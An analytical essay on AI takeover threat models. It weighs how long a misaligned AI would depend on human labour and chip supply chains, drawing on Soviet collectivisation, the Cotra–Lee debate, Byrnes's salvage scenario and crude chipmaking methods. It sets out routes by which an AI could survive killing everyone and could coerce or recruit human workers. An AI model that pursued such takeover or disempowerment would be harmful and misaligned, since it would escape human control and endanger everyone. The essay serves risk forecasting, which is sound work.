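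A planner can also lose information. In the 1930s the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin that peasants along the river Don were close to starvation. Stalin replied that they were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. Sholokhov's letter was a plea for mercy, but it also accurately described the condition of the workforce needed for the next harvest. An AI that didn't care about the peasants could still have used that information, unless it had learned to treat every complaint as sabotage.

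Collectivisation affected the state's information in two opposite ways. Naumenko argues that the government's ban on private food trade stopped places with spare grain from selling it. The ban also hid where the food was, because anyone who revealed a surplus risked a bigger demand next time. But Naumenko also notes, in the slides for a talk titled *Collectivization of Soviet Agriculture and the 1932-1933 Famine*, that officials could see the harvest better where more farms were collective, which made them less likely to take too much by mistake. Better records can protect people when the planner has some reason to leave them enough to live on.

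An indifferent agent would also have reason to keep things that might be useful later. If preserving a collection of seeds takes 10 units of resources, and the seeds have a 2 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000, then using those 10 units saves 20 on average. The same reasoning gives people less protection than seeds, because people need far more resources and may fight back. The agent might decide to record what people know and then do without them. Tacit knowledge would be the hardest part to record, so the agent could discard something valuable while believing that it had a copy.

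A planner's hardest problem is knowing in advance which losses will affect it. *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932-33* reports that well into the summer of 1931, Stalin and his officials expected a record harvest that would let meat and dairy production grow quickly. The harvest was smaller than in 1930, and by January 1932 the country had a third fewer horses than in 1928. The officials who took the fodder may have thought only the peasants would lose by it, but the state lost too when there were too few animals to work the fields.

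An AI could trace such connections much better than Soviet officials did. The link from fodder to horses to ploughing was simple enough that plenty of peasants could have explained it. An AI would have more trouble with connections that nobody had written down or that appeared only after many years.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Human institutions could also become indifferent to people without a hostile AI taking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Citizens can vote and consumers can choose what to buy, but governments also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs them to staff the police. This need gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

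AI could gradually remove this reason. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to rivals that leave more decisions to AI. As AI does more of the work, less income goes to workers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If people earned and spent a much smaller share, companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and could use AI to watch them more closely.

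Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, through investments or government payments, but have little say over where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. The early stages might not look alarming. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while people are still needed for some tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

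Scott's planners often had to give up part of a scheme because they needed the people it harmed, as the Soviet government did when it gave back the gardens. In a fully automated economy, an institution would not need those people, so it could treat them worse without harming itself, even if it became no crueller.

Soviet history suggests that being needed was never very strong protection. The state relied on its peasants for food and labour and still let millions of them die. But it did make concessions within a few years, and Kulveit and colleagues are right that the pressure to make them would weaken if machines replaced the peasants. Their account is less convincing as a forecast, because it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and voters who saw the change coming could use their remaining power to secure a lasting share of the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would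 happen in time, and say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome they describe.

### When indifference leads to worse decisions

The effect of indifference on a planner's choices can be written as a simple condition. Let B be what a scheme would gain for the planner, C what the planner would lose in output and human support, and H the harm that stays with other people. If the planner gives that harm a weight of w, it will go ahead when

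B > C + wH.

An indifferent agent gives no weight to harm done to others (w = 0), so it goes ahead whenever B is greater than C. Suppose a scheme would bring the planner 100 units of benefit and 70 of loss, and do 60 units of harm to others. A planner who gave that harm full weight would refuse, because the loss and the harm add up to 130. An indifferent agent would accept because it ignores the harm, and would come out 30 units ahead.

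But indifference does not raise B or lower C. Scott's planners tended to underestimate what their schemes would cost them, as Stalin did in 1931. Suppose both planners estimated their own cost at 70 units when it was really 130. The humane planner would still refuse because of the harm to others, but the indifferent one would go ahead and lose 30 units.

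## How long an AI would depend on the human economy it simplifies

An AI that underestimated its need for people could wreck human society too early and eventually stop running, because its chips would wear out and its electricity comes from power stations that people maintain. When it could safely do without people depends on how long its hardware would last and how soon it could make more. Know-how that took an AI 30 years to acquire would be a serious obstacle if its chips lasted six years, but much less of one if it could keep enough of them running for 50.

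### Why killing everyone might be suicide

Yudkowsky once wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. The power grid has many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI last about five to seven years. Their supply chain is one of the most complicated in the world, with only a few important companies at each step. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one company in Taiwan makes almost all the specialised chips.

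Better robots would reduce the danger to the AI but not remove it. AI Impacts points out that most people have fully capable hands but still find particular skills hard to learn. The AI could try to force or persuade experts to help, but it would need nearly all the relevant ones, in many countries, not just those easiest to persuade. An AI without long-term goals might not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

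Readers of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a copy of the essay posted for discussion, replied that an AI might find a much simpler way to make chips, or control enough automated industry to keep going for years while it learned the rest. One reply argued that an AI could recover any human skill if it knew the skill had existed and could see and handle things as well as people do. Knowing that something is possible is an advantage the first chipmakers didn't have, but the AI still wouldn't know how long the search would take.

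### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposes a milestone for when AI would no longer depend on the human economy. AI systems are self-sufficient if they and their infrastructure could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. At first the AIs could multiply by making their software more efficient, so more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations.

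The definition depends on both what the AIs could run and what they already run. If AIs could operate power stations but people still did the work, the AIs might not build and deploy enough robots in time after the people died. Cotra expects this gap to be short because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years.

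She also thinks an AI could take over the world and keep control while it still relied on people for important physical tasks. It would need to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone and survive.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

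Part of the gap comes from how many robots they think an AI would need. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asked him whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of good robots began doubling every year. If manufacturers made 10,000 this year and doubled their output annually, in ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and would have made about 20 million in all. That is well short of Lee's 100 million, but it might be enough for a simplified economy that made fewer things.

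Lee accepted that production trends are fairly predictable once production starts, but he thinks reliability is much harder to predict. He recalled that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, yet nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. He allows that AI may never stop depending on the human economy, because machines don't heal the way a cut finger does. Engineers build aircraft that outdo birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and match a bird's efficiency. Cotra replied that AIs might skip ordinary robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find a solution of that kind, but that it could take decades.

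### If the chip workers vanished

In Lee's thought experiment, the chip industry's workers vanish, and the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. He assumes that the plants had already automated most routine tasks and still employed people largely because machines break, so that even the night shift needed someone who knew how a particular machine behaves when it goes wrong.

Cotra's first reply is that an AI might already have worked in chip plants, whereas the rest of humanity would start with very little experience of them. Companies could use reinforcement learning to train an AI on the technicians' work, for example by letting it propose machine settings and rewarding it when more of the chips work. Cotra expects companies to do this because it would be profitable.

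Lee wasn't sure how much a plant's owner would gain by replacing its technicians. If the plant ran no faster without them, the owner would save only their salaries. Cotra answered that AI companies want far more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so the profit would come from opening more plants. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, supports her claim about demand. It says that chip manufacturing is becoming a binding constraint on AI computing power and that new capacity takes years to build. Lee suggested that the main obstacle to opening plants in America may be the difficulty of moving know-how there from Taiwan. If he is right, companies have a strong reason to capture that know-how, but their trouble moving it also suggests that it is hard to capture.

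Cotra's second reply, that an AI could work out unfamiliar jobs by reading and experimenting, depends on how quickly the AI gets results. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, another debate with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast an AI can learn, since it has to wait for real failures before it can learn from them. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in a plant, so someone who changes an early step may wait that long to find out whether the finished chips work. Engineers shorten the wait by measuring wafers along the way and testing many changes at once, and an AI could do the same.

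The two replies imply different timing. An AI would have to train on the technicians' work while there were still technicians, but it could learn by trial after they had gone, provided that its existing chips kept working until it had finished learning.

### Mines, cables and the last one per cent

Lee's other main argument is about work that is scattered around the world. People climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If an economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. He thinks machines may come to do 99 per cent of many jobs and still need a person nearby for the rest.

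A rough calculation shows why the location of the remaining work matters. Suppose an economy has work for a million people at 10,000 sites, and machines take over 99 per cent of it. The remaining work would occupy 10,000 people if they could all be in one place. But if every site must have someone on hand day and night, covering the 168-hour week takes at least 4.2 people per site working 40 hours each, or 42,000 in total. With 1,000 larger sites, 4,200 people could cover every shift, so the economy would need only the 10,000 required for the work itself.

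An AI could reduce the number of people it needed by concentrating its economy as well as by improving its robots. It would have no reason to maintain cables to people's homes, and it could put its chip plants, data centres and power supply close together. It would have less choice about where to mine, because mines have to be where the ore is. It could choose large deposits and design the mines for machines, and Binder's count of the tasks in heavy industry suggests that much of the remaining work would be coarse. But the last few repairs would still have to be done at the mines, even if they were as far away as Chile.

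Near the end of the debate, Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could probably still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something". His forecast therefore depends less on whether anyone can copy the human hand, but it has to include the time needed to replace a lot of machines. The redesign would also require someone who knows which knobs matter.

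### Living off the chips that already exist

AI Impacts assumes that an AI would need the grid and a supply of new chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, by contrast, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) discusses scenarios in which a small team's system quickly becomes superintelligent while using very little computing power. In the discussion that followed, he imagined a world where everyone had died and one AI remained, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots.

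With another salvaged chip and solar panel, the robots could set up a second AI. They could also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and there are good chips in ordinary houses and many more in data centres. The robots could be simple, since students have built fingerless ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. The AI would take a long time to learn to make chips, but it could run on salvaged hardware while it learned.

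A critic objected that power stations would fail within weeks and that the grid might collapse within days. Byrnes had included the solar panel to avoid this problem. Many household panels switch off when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful engineer could keep them running with car batteries and wire. The critic then agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chain, though painfully and slowly. However, the critic expected the first AIs capable of transforming the world to need much more computing power than Byrnes assumed. Another participant doubted that the robots could multiply, because each one built from scrap might be less precise than the last, and building it would wear out the original.

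The amount of computing power matters because it determines how many spare chips an AI would have. Suppose it salvages S chips, needs M of them to keep going, and runs them all. If chips fail at random after an average of L years, the number left after t years is about S·e^(−t/L), which falls to M when

t = L ln(S/M).

If the salvaged chips lasted six years on average, an AI that needed half of them would have about four years before too few still worked. An AI that needed only a hundredth of them would have about 28 years. Byrnes thinks careful cooling could make chips last for decades, and with an average life of 20 years, the AI that needed a hundredth would have 92 years. Keeping the spares switched off until they were needed could extend that much further.

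If restarting the chip industry took "decades", as Lee says, the first AI would therefore not survive, but the others might. The strongest current models each run on many chips, so they are closer to the AI the critic had in mind. Power is a smaller problem than chips. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over the year, so a data-centre chip that draws 700 watts would need some batteries and about nine panels, which would fit on the roof of a large house.

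An AI living on salvage would not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, because it could not keep making copies forever. It would also risk running out of salvage before it learned to make chips. But the chips it made would not have to be as good as the ones it was using.

### How crude the new chips could be

The best current chips depend on machines that, as of 2026, only the Dutch company ASML has built, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains*. These machines fire lasers at tiny droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that emits light at the exact wavelength needed to print very fine patterns. The 12-nanometre generation of chips, which manufacturers introduced in the 2010s, doesn't require these machines.

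*Defying Moore* estimates what an AI would lose by going back to that generation. It divides a program's running time into three shares. One share (r_b) depends on how fast data can move to and from memory, one (r_c) on how fast the chip can calculate, and one (r_l) on delays. If a newer process speeds up these parts by factors of s_b, s_c and s_l, the whole program speeds up by

1 / (r_b/s_b + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l).

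For language models, memory takes about 0.26 of the time, calculation 0.64 and delays 0.10. Going from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre chips of the same size makes calculation about 14.5 times as fast and, on a middling assumption, shortens delays by a factor of 2.6, but it does not speed up memory. The overall speed-up is therefore 1/(0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039), or about 2.9.

An AI that used the older process would need roughly three times as many chips for the same work, and their circuits would draw more than twice the power. That seems tolerable if it removes the need for ASML's most advanced machines, but the estimate assumes that the chips can still have fast memory, which only a few companies can make. A 12-nanometre plant also has hundreds of delicate steps. Going back a decade would leave the AI with less to learn, but most of Lee's problem would remain.

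Other comparisons show a much larger gap between old and new chips, but they include gains from better design as well as better manufacturing. CSET's 2020 report *AI Chips* put the cost of using older or general-purpose chips for AI at tens to thousands of times that of using the best ones. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100, a chip from 2016, at 5.5 times the price. An AI could make a modern design with an old manufacturing process, so it would lose much less than a factor of 200 in performance.

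A much cruder plant already exists in Japan. The trade journal Nanoindustry describes the Minimal Fab system, in which each half-inch wafer travels between machines in a sealed container. Only the inside of each machine has to be clean, so the building doesn't need filtered air. The developers estimate that a plant would cost $5–10 million, about a thousandth of the price of a conventional one.

The loss in performance is large. At the time of Nanoindustry's account, the system's own lithography could not make features smaller than 500 nanometres, roughly the scale of Intel's early Pentium processors, which had about 3 million transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. The developers say the system can process about 10,000 wafers a week. Even if each wafer held as many transistors as an early Pentium, a week's output would contain fewer than half as many as one H100.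 Such a plant could make controllers for motors and pumps, but it could not make replacements for the chips that run a large AI.

Minimal Fab might still be a good place for an AI to learn. In a conventional plant, a batch of wafers goes through about two steps a day, while Minimal Fab can do about 30. A 300-step process would take 10 days instead of 150, so an AI could run 15 experiments one after another in the time a conventional plant takes to run one. This strengthens Cotra's second reply, though some of what the AI learned about coarse features would not apply to fine ones.

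Byrnes suggested simplifying a different part of the process, by drawing patterns on the wafer with a beam of electrons instead of printing them with light. The machines are much easier to build and can draw very fine lines, but they are slow. *Electron beam throughput from raster to imaging* (Zywno, 2016) describes an experimental one that took about an hour per wafer. ASML's machines print roughly 200 an hour, so matching one would take about 200 electron-beam machines at that speed, and many more if the finest patterns took longer. *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* (Lapedus) reports that chipmakers use the method for research and specialised products but not for mainstream chips. An AI with cheap labour and no competitors might accept the expense, but it would still have to learn the etching, coating and cleaning that come between patterns.

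Nobody seems to have worked out the simplest supply chain that could make chips good enough for a capable AI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anyone estimates how hard particular technologies would be for AIs to develop. The only public example it gives is Binder's work on energy, which includes a design for a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks. That would help with electricity, but chips are harder to make.

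### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI could also use people for physical work without needing their expertise. Cotra described workers wearing head cameras that showed the AI what they were doing and earpieces that let it tell them what to do next. Lee agreed that an AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

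Davidson and Hadshar treat AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion, because it needs smarter AI but no new robots. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, organisations would become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round down. The estimate for workers comes from the gap between average workers and the best ones. But some of the best workers may be better because of tacit skill, which an AI can't supply through an earpiece.

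Simplification would help the AI before it made people unnecessary. If workers only had to swap modules, a plant could stop needing experts but would still need the workers. As long as it did, the AI would have its own reasons to keep some people alive and working, even if it cared little about them.

The number of people an AI needed would affect how easily they could resist it. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine the number falling to thousands while millions of robots do most of the work, but Lee thinks it would stay far higher because many scattered tasks would still need people. Tens of millions of people could strike or sabotage machines in many places at once. If the AI needed only thousands or hundreds, Cotra points out, it might manage with people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it.

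### What would favour each forecast

Both debaters would watch how many humanoid robots manufacturers make and how quickly robot hands improve. Cotra also wants to know whether good hands are missing because nobody knows how to make them or because making them isn't yet profitable, and asked whether $100 million would be enough to build a great one. Lee would look especially at cost and repairs. Prices are already low. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But a low price matters less if the robot's elbow wears out in a week, so the number of hours a robot works between repairs would be more informative.

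If specialised robots spread through mines and factories while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would see automation taking over more of the supply chain. Lee would see a sign that people were still essential, because he expects each specialised robot to need a person to load, unload or repair it.

Chip plants could test his thought experiment more directly. If an AI and a crew of newcomers brought a new plant up to normal yields without help from experienced technicians, that would be strong evidence for Cotra's view. If every new plant still needed veterans from Taiwan, Lee's forecast would look more plausible, even if AI had taken over most office work.

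Cotra would most like someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and count how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. The count would have to be of people rather than labour per chip, because if chip production doubled with the same workforce, each chip would take half as much labour but the AIs would depend on just as many people.
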